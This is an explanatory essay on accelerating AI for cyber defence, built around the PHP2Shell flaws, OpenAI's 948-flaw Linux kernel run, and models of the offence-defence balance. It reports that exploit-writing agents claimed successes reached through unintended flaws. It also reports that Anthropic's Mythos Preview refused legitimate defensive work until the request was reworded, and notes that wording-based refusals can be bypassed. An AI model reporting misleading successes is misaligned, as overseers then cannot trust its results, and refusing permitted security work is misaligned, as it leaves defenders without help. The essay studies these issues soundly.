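# Should AI for cyber defence be accelerated so that defenders fix software flaws before attackers find them?

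## What is proposed, and how does a software flaw become an attack?

AI-assisted cyber defence uses artificial intelligence to find and repair mistakes in software, and to spot or block attacks that rely on them. Security teams have used automated tools for decades, but in 2025 and 2026 general-purpose language models became good enough at reading and testing code to do much of the work that had needed a specialist. A model that can find a weakness for a system's owner can also find it for an intruder. The most capable AI models at a given time are called frontier models, and a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide who may use them. By October 2026, the number of software flaws found that year was on course to be roughly double the previous record, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

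People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to do. Some want defenders to have the best models as early as possible. Others also want developers to build stronger models sooner, so that defenders find each flaw before attackers do. Critics answer that the same skill helps attackers, that repairs lag behind discoveries, and that racing leaves everyone less time to prepare. Most of these claims concern a particular stage in the life of a flaw. Nearly all of those stages can be seen in PHP2Shell, the nickname for a group of flaws in the programming language PHP that became public in October 2026.

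### From a mistake in the code to a repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An exploit can appear years after the flaw it uses, and most flaws never lead to an attack. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told the Japan Times that attackers have historically exploited about 5–6% of known vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a PHP vulnerability*.

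PHP is a language that runs on web servers, where it receives a visitor's request, fetches the data and assembles the page. About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use it, according to W3Techs survey figures cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. PHP2Shell covers two vulnerabilities in the language's own engine, each with its own entry (a CVE) in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The advisory in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes both. In one, PHP runs out of memory while setting up a request, and the clean-up routine then treats the incomplete internal data as valid. In the other, data from one request is still treated as valid after its memory has been released, and a later request handled by the same process may use whatever that memory now contains. An attacker who can influence the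 contents of the memory in either case may be able to make the server run commands without logging in. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

The fullest dated account of the discovery is the PHP developers' own review, which the Japanese outlet @IT summarises in *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). In 2024 a contractor who was repairing the findings of an outside audit noticed signs of the memory problem. Nobody could show a way to attack through it, each proposed repair risked breaking something else, and the work stalled. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit with OpenAI's tools, at the request of the PHP Foundation, which pays for work on the language. By 11 August it had a working way to run commands on a server. The AI-assisted team had turned an oddity that the developers already knew about into an exploit in under two weeks. The Vanguard USA's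 *PHP2Shell* reports that a researcher at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, told WIRED the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". A human still decided where the model should look, as the consultant Daniel Card points out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

Other teams found the flaw at almost the same time. OpenAI's researchers reported the same root cause on 11 August, the same day as Calif. Wiz started its own investigation on 19 August and reported a different route of attack on the 24th, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. Security researchers call it rediscovery when someone independently finds a flaw that another party already knows about. The dated reports came from separate teams, but their methods were less independent. Calif was working inside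 an OpenAI programme with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used that same model alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports. Three expert teams with overlapping tools reported the flaw within a fortnight, so a fourth could plausibly have found it without telling anyone.

A well-meaning finder then practises coordinated disclosure, telling the maintainer privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. A maintainer is a person responsible for a piece of software, often an unpaid volunteer. PHP is better off than many projects but still thinly staffed. Its foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Maintainers start with triage, which means checking whether a reported flaw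 is real, how serious it is and in what order to fix it. @IT reported that since July 2026 the PHP team had published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. To repair PHP2Shell, the team had to change central parts of the engine without breaking the programs and extensions built on it. The repair took 71 days from Calif's report to the public release.

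Shortly before a release, maintainers usually tell more people about the flaw. Linux distributions and companies that support old versions received the PHP patches in advance so they could prepare their own packages. Telling more people saves time later but makes a leak more likely, and here the secrecy failed several times in a day. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two catalogue numbers began to circulate online. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a self-employed consultant who had posted them on a forum later apologised, saying his contact had told him there was no embargo. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. At 07:41 UTC on the 21st, the security company Chainguard released software images that already contained the fix, more than six hours early.

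The PHP team had meanwhile brought the release forward from 22 to 21 October, at 14:00 UTC, and PHP's notices date the advisory to the 21st. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its warning the same day, which is also the date of the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US spy agency urges worldwide website updates after cybersecurity flaws exposed* (2026). The agency was unusually blunt in telling organisations to take offline any server they could not fix at once. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution.

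A fix protects users only once it is installed. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. A vulnerability whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere is called an N-day. PHP is an example of why the gap can be long. The security firm Wordfence points out in The Straits Times' *Patch or go dark* that owners of WordPress sites could not rely on automatic updates, because those do not update PHP itself. People on shared hosting had to wait for their provider. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported with ordinary updates, although it did publish minimal source code fixes for three of those versions, for people able to build PHP themselves.

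### Where an attacker can strike

Until August 2026, anyone who had worked out the exploit could have used it against undefended servers whose owners had no warning. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is publicly available. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, AI found these flaws before attackers did, and no evidence of an earlier attack has come to light.

What happened before publication is less clear. Amazon runs a network of decoy servers, or honeypots, that attract attacks so that researchers can study them. One of them logged an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before publication. The attempt came through a commercial anonymisation network, which suggested to Amazon's researchers that a hostile actor was behind it. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes the company as saying that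 "it remains unclear how the actor acquired exploit information". Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*, which relays WIRED, reports that Amazon's analysts found the entry only on 21 October, while reviewing old records. The known leaks cannot explain the attempt, because the earliest came three days after it. Xataka adds that there is no evidence that AI explains it either. An undetected leak from someone who knew about the flaw would fit the facts, as would an independent discovery that was never reported. Amazon could not say whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

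Publication then gave everyone the information at once, including attackers, who can compare the repaired code with the old code to see what changed. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the announcement. It counted tens of thousands in the 45 minutes afterwards, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and soon millions.

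The early reports often failed to distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. Security people describe a flaw as "exploited in the wild" when someone has used it in a real attack rather than a test or demonstration, but they do not always say whether the attack worked. On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no exploitation, while the NSA expected it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*. Amazon was already describing the flaws as broadly exploited. The security company Sophos reported a successful breach at a customer but withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scanning and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

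The first confirmed successes date from 24 October. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) reports that attackers ran commands 35 times on three decoy servers set up by the researcher Adel Karimi. The servers were deliberately easy targets, so the result proves that the method works but is weak evidence about ordinary sites. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the attackers first obtained data from the server's memory and then used it to run a command, and that a second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding. Modern systems shuffle the location of code in memory at each start, so an attacker usually needs leaked memory data to locate it. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security thinks this shuffling partly explains why most of the public exploits failed.

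ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that CISA put both flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to patch. About three weeks after the release, ITPro counted only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Brett Goldstein, who directs a security laboratory at Vanderbilt University, claims in a Hindustan Times op-ed, *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, that attackers broke into systems in four countries within days, but he names no victim and no source. ITPro's smaller count is safer to use, though some intrusions stay hidden for months.

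### Four proposals that often travel together

Calls to "accelerate AI for defence" can mean at least four things.

The most modest proposal is staged access, which means releasing a capable model to vetted defenders before, or instead of, the public. It can be done with existing models. The aim is a head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. OpenAI offers staged access through its Daybreak programme, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing is similar. A Times Leader editorial urges the White House to extend such access to as many vetted defenders as possible.

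A different proposal is to pay for more defensive use of AI and for repairing flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme behind the PHP audit, security engineers check findings before they reach a maintainer, then help write the fixes and tests. Alongside the PHP release, the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access for organisations that run critical services with few security staff, according to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站*. Goldstein proposes that the United States and its allies pay the leading laboratories to run their best models continuously on the code that the world depends on.

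Others would build tools that help defence more than attack, an approach known as differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Secure automatic updating, which the Times Leader editorial says government purchasing rules should require, is a fairly clear case, since it fixes flaws and offers an intruder little. Other tools are harder to classify. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a future sketched by OpenAI in which constant internet-wide scanning either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites itself, but a list of every unpatched site would be just as useful to a criminal.

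The most ambitious proposal is to train more capable models sooner than developers otherwise would, so that defenders can find flaws that today's models miss. Goldstein comes close to proposing this when he calls the lead of American laboratories "the most valuable defensive asset we have" and warns that it is shrinking. But he asks for continuous scanning, public money and quick testing of each powerful new model that anyone can download, all of which could be done even if AI development continued at its present pace or slowed.

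In practice these categories overlap. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, one tier of Daybreak offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to be better at finding zero-days and chaining exploits together, and to refuse fewer risky requests. This tier is both an access programme and a gain in attacking skill. The PHP audit, by contrast, needed an existing model, a skilled firm and some organised help for the maintainers. Supporters of faster frontier development would reply that the existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been the next frontier model not long before.

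### The argument for acceleration

The argument below combines points from Goldstein, OpenAI and the Times Leader editorial, though none of them sets it out in full or endorses every step.

1. *Attackers will get the capability anyway.* Goldstein's reason is the spread of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, safety controls included. He puts them mere months behind the closed frontier. If he is right, withholding a capability from defenders does not keep it from attackers for long.

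2. *Defenders can have it first.* OpenAI calls the interval the "Defender's Window": a limited period in which organisations can use frontier models to find and patch their flaws before the same abilities become widely available to attackers, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) explains. The premise requires that the window exists, and also that the people who look after important software get through it.

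3. *Fixing flaws deprives attackers of them.* This depends on two quantities. One is how often attackers would have found the same flaws, which is why rediscovery matters. The other is how many flaws remain. If the supply is small, each repair makes a dent, and if it is practically endless, attackers simply move on to the next.

4. *Fixes arrive in time.* "In time" covers the whole path from report to installation. In the PHP case the first recorded attempt came 67 days after Calif's report, with the public fix still four days off.

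5. *The gain outweighs the added danger.* Finding a flaw and proving that it is exploitable creates knowledge that can escape, and models built for the purpose can too. Tom's Hardware raises the awkward version of this point: without AI, the PHP flaws might never have been exploitable, and so might have stayed effectively harmless.

*Therefore developers and governments should accelerate AI for cyber defence.*

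The argument needs stronger premises for some of the four proposals than for others. For early access and paid repair, "the capability" belongs to models that already exist, and the added danger comes from wider use of them. For a faster frontier, the premises must hold for models not yet built, and the second premise must hold in a stronger form. Let D be the date on which defenders get some capability and A the date on which attackers get a comparable one, so that the head start is A − D. Suppose faster development makes D six months earlier. If attackers follow the frontier at a fixed distance, A also becomes six months earlier, so the head start stays the same and everyone has six months less to prepare for the capability. The head start grows only if A moves by less than D does.

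## How does AI find, exploit and fix flaws?

Repairing software with AI involves several different tasks, and an attacker would care about only some of them. Advocates of acceleration treat these tasks as a single capability that defenders and attackers both want.

### From reading code to proposing a fix

Two older kinds of tool already search code for flaws automatically. A static analyser reads a program without running it and flags patterns that often accompany mistakes. A fuzzer runs the program repeatedly on malformed input to try to make it crash. InfoQ (2026) reports security researcher Thomas Ptacek's view that analysers generate large numbers of hypothetical bugs that take people a lot of work to check, while fuzzers produce crashes without context that can stay unresolved for months. A language model can also read the surrounding code, work out what it is meant to do, and explain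 how an outsider's input would reach the mistake and what the outsider would gain.

Agents usually do this work. An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps without a person prompting each one. It first chooses targets, because a large program contains far more code than the agent can examine closely. It looks for places where the program handles data from untrusted sources or decides what a user may do. It then forms a hypothesis about a flaw in one of these places, for instance that a function relies on a permission check that one route through the program skips. To test the hypothesis, the agent writes a short piece of code that should trigger the flaw and runs it on an isolated copy of the program. If the test fails, the agent uses the result to revise its hypothesis and tries again. If the test succeeds, a separate check confirms the result, and the agent drafts a fix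 for a person to review. OpenAI describes much the same sequence for Aardvark, its agent for finding and repairing flaws.

Models can also run the older tools. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits, working under Patch the Planet, used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build, in less than a day, a fuzzing laboratory covering dozens of entry points. They estimate that building it by hand would have taken at least several weeks, according to OpenAI.

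However, a single agent told to find vulnerabilities in a large program does poorly. Cloudflare learned this when it tried AI on its own code. Most recently, it ran Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, on more than fifty of its repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one agent session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before the model's working memory fills up.

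Cloudflare therefore split the job. One set of agents maps the program and notes where its trusted and untrusted parts meet. About fifty others search in parallel, each for one type of mistake in one small area. Another agent tries to disprove each result. It has different instructions and cannot report findings of its own. If a flaw is in a shared library, further agents trace whether an outsider's input can reach it through the programs that use the library. Cloudflare considers this tracing the most important stage, because a flaw that no outsider can reach is far less urgent.

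The disproving agent is needed because a model asked to find bugs will report them, in Cloudflare's words, "whether the code has any or not". Most such findings are hedged with "possibly" or "could in theory", and someone has to dismiss each one. Mythos Preview produced fewer of them and was better at combining several minor flaws into one serious one. Other frontier models found a fair number of the same bugs but tended to stop before establishing whether anyone could exploit them. Cloudflare did not publish a count of the flaws found or an estimate of those missed, so its account is better evidence about how to organise the work than about how complete the results are.

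### The Linux run of October 2026

The most detailed figures come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Sean Heelan describes finding one previously unknown kernel flaw with OpenAI's model o3 and "no scaffolding, no agentic frameworks, no tool use". By April 2026, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had found five confirmed kernel flaws with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to InfoQ. In June, OpenAI reported 24 working kernel exploits. On 4 November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported 948 flaws from a single run with a cyber model it had not yet released, more than five times the total from a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol.

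All 948 are local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone who already has a limited account on a machine, or has taken over one of its programs, gain full administrator (root) control. None of them is enough on its own to enter a machine from the internet, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026).

OpenAI's first group of agents, the scouts, picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that a user with few privileges can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group, the analysts, read that code and listed possible bugs. Triage agents then tried to trigger each bug in an isolated virtual machine. Exploit-writing agents tried to use the most promising bugs to gain root on a common desktop version of Linux with its standard protections switched on. Finally, the system grouped exploits that relied on the same flaw and drafted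 a patch for each flaw. The counts below are OpenAI's own, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* and Enter.co's *OpenAI*.

| Stage | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Code selected | 2.8 million of more than 40 million lines, divided into 5,034 targets |
| Possible flaws listed | 2,308, within 12 hours |
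| Flaws reproduced in a test | 1,724 (74.7%), in 30 hours |
| Reproduced flaws assessed as giving root | 1,238 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws, each with a proposed patch | 948 |

The agents also built working proofs for 291 flaws that leak protected information, which the headline figure leaves out.

Punto Informatico's label of false positives for the 584 candidates that the agents could not reproduce is probably too harsh. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, only 3% of these candidates came from incorrect analysis by the model, and a test can fail to trigger a real flaw.

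A successful test can also mislead. In an early run, the exploit-writing agents claimed 200 successes, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through an unknown flaw instead of the one the agent was supposed to be testing. The agents had taken control of the machine, so a simple check for root access would have passed all 200. But those 20 results gave no evidence about the assigned flaw, and a maintainer who relied on them could have misjudged its urgency. OpenAI tightened the task's rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw. Its researchers also review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

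The patches needed work too. OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and told it to follow the practices of nearby code, run static checks and look for variants of the same mistake. Clubic's *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux* reports that several early patches still risked slowing the kernel down or missing variants. OpenAI revised the process and has since sent hundreds of reports with patches, starting with the most serious flaws. Maintainers decide whether to accept the patches, and Clubic adds that OpenAI has not said how many they have accepted. Some headlines therefore overstate the result when they say "found and patched 948 flaws".

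The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits (OpenAI's charge for using its models), or about $1,280 per distinct flaw. OpenAI treats this as an upper limit because it expects to make the process cheaper. However, the figure understates the full cost because it excludes training the model and the time people spent checking the results. The scan and manual analysis together took ten days.

OpenAI also compared the cost with the prizes of $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a single exploit of this type. At those prices, the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. The comparison shows how far the cost of producing one exploit has fallen, but the prizes were set when such exploits were scarce, and no contest would pay them for nearly a thousand exploits.

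A smaller test is more informative about protection. OpenAI tested the system on an adapted version of a hardened kernel that Google uses for its bounty programme and that has fewer parts exposed to attack. The system produced 21 root exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. Hardening seems to have left far fewer openings, but each one that remained cost only a little more to exploit.

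Nobody outside OpenAI has repeated the October run, but some outside evidence supports its results. Linux developers had already fixed 61 of the same flaws by the time the analysis ended, and external specialists who saw ten of the exploitation techniques said the techniques were new to them. TechRadar said the report reads partly like marketing for the unnamed model. The maintainers' verdicts on the remaining reports will be a better test of the 948 than anything OpenAI can publish.

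Those verdicts still won't show how many flaws the agents missed, because nobody knows how many the kernel contains. In its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws in real open source programs, so the total was known. Competing teams built systems that had to find and repair the flaws without human help. According to DARPA, the systems in the August 2025 final together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. A typical entrant did worse than these combined figures, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The models behind those systems are also more than a year old.

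### Does the skill divide into defence and offence?

Defenders have good reasons to build exploits too. OpenAI's team said the hard part of the Linux project came after discovery, when it had to decide which findings could be reproduced, what protection each one defeated and which deserved a maintainer's attention first. A working exploit helps with all three decisions. In the PHP case, Calif's exploit made a long-known oddity urgent.

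A defender does not always need a full exploit. A test that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, and a maintainer can write a patch from that test alone. A full exploit mainly shows how serious the flaw is. This matters a great deal when maintainers have more reports than time, and would matter less if repairs took so little effort that they could fix every flaw. Defenders' need for exploits therefore depends partly on the shortage of people to write and check patches.

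Developers cannot easily leave exploit-building out of a capable model, because much of the ability seems to come with general progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist says that cybersecurity ability emerged when models became better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of data, and that nobody could have known in advance at what point it would appear. Anthropic has likewise attributed Mythos Preview's abilities to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, training a model to be much better at general programming will also make it better at breaking into systems, even if its developers don't intend this.

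But general progress is only part of the explanation. OpenAI also trains specialised cyber models, including the one behind the October run, presumably because the extra training helps. The same essay concedes that step-by-step reasoning has made models drastically more capable without improving their score on text prediction. Developers can choose how much attacking skill to add beyond what a strong general model inevitably has.

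For a short time, finding flaws and exploiting them looked like separate skills. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that its model Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The model had found flaws in the Firefox browser, all since repaired, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A month after that statement, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment and gained partial control in 29 further cases. A model can therefore be better at defence than attack at a given level of ability, but Anthropic's next major advance erased that gap, and it would be unwise to plan on it reopening by itself.

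OpenAI's safety rules also treat finding and exploiting flaws together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company put its model GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, Critical, because the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. A defender auditing a large company would want a model with almost exactly these abilities.

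A model's refusals do not reliably separate defenders from attackers. The version of Mythos Preview that Cloudflare received lacked the additional safeguards of publicly available models, yet it sometimes refused legitimate work. In one case it found and confirmed several serious memory bugs, then declined to write a demonstration exploit until someone reworded the request. In another it refused to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. Defenders and attackers may make the same request in the same words, so refusals based on wording will stop some defenders and let some attackers through.

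Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, conclude that defenders need AI agents that attack their own systems before attackers do. They argue that skilled attackers have always been scarce, so they have concentrated on a few valuable targets or used crude automated tools on many. AI agents make tailored attacks cheap enough to try on thousands of systems, and an attacker who pays almost nothing per attempt can profit even if very few succeed. Refusals and filters do not stop someone who runs an open-weight model and can retrain it. Existing defensive tools list possible flaws but are poor at predicting how an attack would unfold.

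The paper proposes tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents trained to find flaws in real software instead of following a fixed script. Offensive agents would stay inside closed, audited practice environments, and developers would use what those agents learn to train separate agents that can only defend.

Events since the paper appeared in February 2026 have strengthened its premises. It allowed that agents might not routinely discover unknown flaws, which looks far too cautious after the October run. The paper's conclusion is harder to accept in full. The PHP audit succeeded with an existing model, so the case for *using* AI to attack one's own systems is strong. The paper's reasons less directly support the need to *train* models to be better at attack. The plan for defence-only agents is also hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that removing attack examples from training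 data fails because attacks can come from general reasoning about systems. An agent that understands a flaw well enough to repair it would need much of that same reasoning.

### Tasks that mostly serve defenders

The clearest difference between attack and defence is that defenders have to write patches. An attacker needs one route that works and seldom has reason to repair the code. A patch has to close every variant of the flaw while leaving the rest of the program as it was, and models still get this wrong. When Cloudflare let Mythos Preview write some patches, a few fixed the original bug but silently broke something else the code depended on.

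Fixing a flaw also involves a good deal of work besides writing the patch. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal system that merges duplicate reports, finds the person responsible for each piece of code, sends reviewers a tested patch with the evidence, and tests the fix again after deployment. Very little of this would help a criminal, so better AI for these tasks is about as close as the field comes to a purely defensive gain. Such AI is already in wide use. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, said in November that AI-driven fixes had become so common he would probably stop mentioning them, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*. Some of the work still takes an attacker's skill, because a good way to check a patch is to try to get round it.

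Defenders also have an advantage when their source code is private. Cloudflare's agents could read the company's code, build it, run it and learn from its design how the parts fit together. An outsider would have to infer much of this from the service's behaviour. If both sides use equally capable models, the owner should usually find more flaws. Defenders of Linux and PHP lack this advantage because anyone can read the code, and more systems depend on these programs than on any others. The advantage may shrink for private software too. Zhuo and colleagues write that attackers have been held back partly by the effort of reverse engineering, working out how a program functions from its finished form, and they expect agents to reduce this kind of effort.

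Unreliable results also favour the attacker during the search for flaws. An attacker can discard a hundred failed attempts and keep the one that works, but a defender who passes on a hundred false reports wastes the time of the people who write the fixes. Once a flaw is found, the attacker has the harder task. A defender's exploit only has to work once, in a test environment the defender controls, while an attacker's has to work on someone else's machine, with unknown settings and perhaps with someone watching. Most of the public PHP2Shell exploits failed outside the laboratory.

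## Does better AI favour attackers or defenders in theory?

Some features of this work help attackers and others help defenders, so listing them doesn't settle who gains overall. Researchers frame the question in terms of the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent a successful attack. The idea comes from the study of war, where it described how easily one army could take territory from another. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved. A spy agency that wants one ministry's files faces a different balance from a gang that will extort any company it can reach, even if both use the same AI model.

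Rebecca Slayton made the related argument in *International Security* in 2017 that the balance in cyberspace depends on the skill of particular organisations and what operations cost them, not on technology alone. Zhuo and colleagues cite her for their point about scarce skill, some of which AI now supplies to both sides. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore recommends asking how AI shifts the balance, since governments will want to push it towards defence wherever it stands now.

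### Advantages on each side

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual argument that attackers have the advantage, but disputes its conclusion. On this argument, an attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender has to stop every attack. An attacker can also fail repeatedly and keep trying. Defenders spend more and wait longer to get fixes installed, and unlike intruders, they must keep their systems running throughout.

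After breaking in, an intruder usually still has to look around the network, find something valuable, and copy or encrypt it. The owner can catch the intruder at any of these steps, which weakens the claim that attackers need only one flaw. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, are pessimistic about most companies but still expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in detection. Defenders also choose which systems to build and which code to run, and they can have AI review that code before anyone outside sees it.

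Phishing, or tricking people with deceptive messages, shows how detection limits an attacker. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models an attacker who sends several emails to one organisation and succeeds if someone clicks before any person or filter raises the alarm. Each extra message increases both the chance of a click and the chance of getting caught. With ordinary phishing emails, which 3% of recipients click on, the attacker does best by sending 26, which gives a 28% chance of success. If AI writes messages good enough for a 30% click rate, the chance rises to 84% with only nine messages. If filters also improve until they flag a quarter of such messages, the chance falls back to 28%. The 84% figure is sensitive to how often recipients report a message. The paper prints a reporting rate of 1.5% beside it, but the formula gives 84% at a rate of 0.5% and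 about 77% at 1.5%.

### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Older definitions often treated the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio. If it takes $3 million of attack to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is three to one, and it stays three to one when both budgets double. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. For example, a wall along half of a border leaves the other half open, so doubling the wall's length far more than doubles its value.

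Their model of software flaws works in the same way. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *x* and the defender finds *y*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. The defender misses any given flaw with probability 1 − *y*/*N*, so the attacker can expect *x*(1 − *y*/*N*) zero-days. The table applies this formula to an invented program with 100 flaws, assuming both sides always find the same number.

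| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Zero-days left to the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When each side has found only a few of the flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so nearly everything the attacker finds is new to the defender. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, it has already fixed most of those the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their model treats better AI as extra effort by both sides.

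The same invented program illustrates two of the proposals for acceleration, early access for defenders and faster frontier development for everyone. If each side finds 30 flaws, the attacker has 21 zero-days. If only the defender gets better tools and finds 40, the attacker has 18. If both sides improve and find 40, the attacker has 24. Early access for defenders lowers the attacker's total at every level of effort, provided the attacker's effort stays the same. Raising everyone's ability lowers it only if each side already finds at least half the flaws, or if the jump takes both sides well past that point. With 80 each, for example, the attacker would have 16. A supporter of faster frontier development could reasonably argue for passing the halfway point quickly. However, the model has a single round and does not represent time, so it cannot be used to estimate the damage attackers would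 do before then.

These numbers are based on three simplifying assumptions: the two sides search independently, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern persists with diminishing returns, and that overlapping discoveries help the defender. In the extreme case where both sides find the same 30 flaws, the attacker has no zero-days. Similar AI tools may well lead both sides to the same flaws, as they seem to have done with the PHP flaw.

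The problem of new flaws is harder to dismiss, because defenders have to find mistakes faster than programmers add them, and AI is also helping programmers write far more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automated flaw discovery to be ambiguous. They thought it would clearly favour defence in the long term if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their software and outpace the arrival of new ones.

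### Speed, creativity and the race to patch

Lohn and Jackson start from how the discovery of flaws slows over time. Past research suggests that the rate of new finds follows a power law, *c*/*t*^*k*, where *t* is the time spent searching, *c* sets the initial rate, and *k* sets how quickly that rate falls. Basic fuzzing has an exponent of about 3, so 99% of the flaws it will ever find after the first day turn up by day ten. For a large group of people working separately and pooling their results, the exponent is about 0.4, so searching ten times as long finds about four times as many flaws, and the total has no upper limit.

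If the exponent is above 1, a faster tool finds the last of the flaws sooner, perhaps before the software goes on sale. If it is below 1, a faster tool keeps finding more flaws, which attackers can use and defenders have to repair. Lohn and Jackson therefore recommend making discovery faster and warn against making it more creative.

That recommendation is awkward for today's AI agents, which read code and form hypotheses much as people do. Their exponent may be low, but neither published value describes them. OpenAI's October run did find far more Linux flaws than its July run, so the older model had evidently missed many. The warning also assumes that the extra flaws reach attackers or stay open for some time, which doesn't happen when a company finds and repairs them before release.

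Another model covers what happens after someone discloses a flaw, using delays that earlier researchers had measured. About 80% of flaws had a patch ready on the day of disclosure, and about half had a working exploit within 50 days. Installation was slower, and after 100 days only about half of machines had patches for half of the flaws. If users installed patches five times faster, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about 25%. Lohn and Jackson also report a "400 percent" decrease in exposed computers at day 100. A quantity cannot fall by more than 100%, so this is best read as a large improvement.

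Their most relevant result concerns AI that speeds up both sides equally. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary of the work from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that 30% more systems would be exposed at day 100 if developers could write patches instantly and attackers could write exploits instantly. Most patches were ready in time anyway, so defenders would gain little, while attackers would save weeks. The delays used in this estimate date from before 2022. Attackers have since become much quicker, as the rush to exploit the PHP flaw showed, so part of the predicted shift has probably happened already.

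### The case for a short-term attacker advantage

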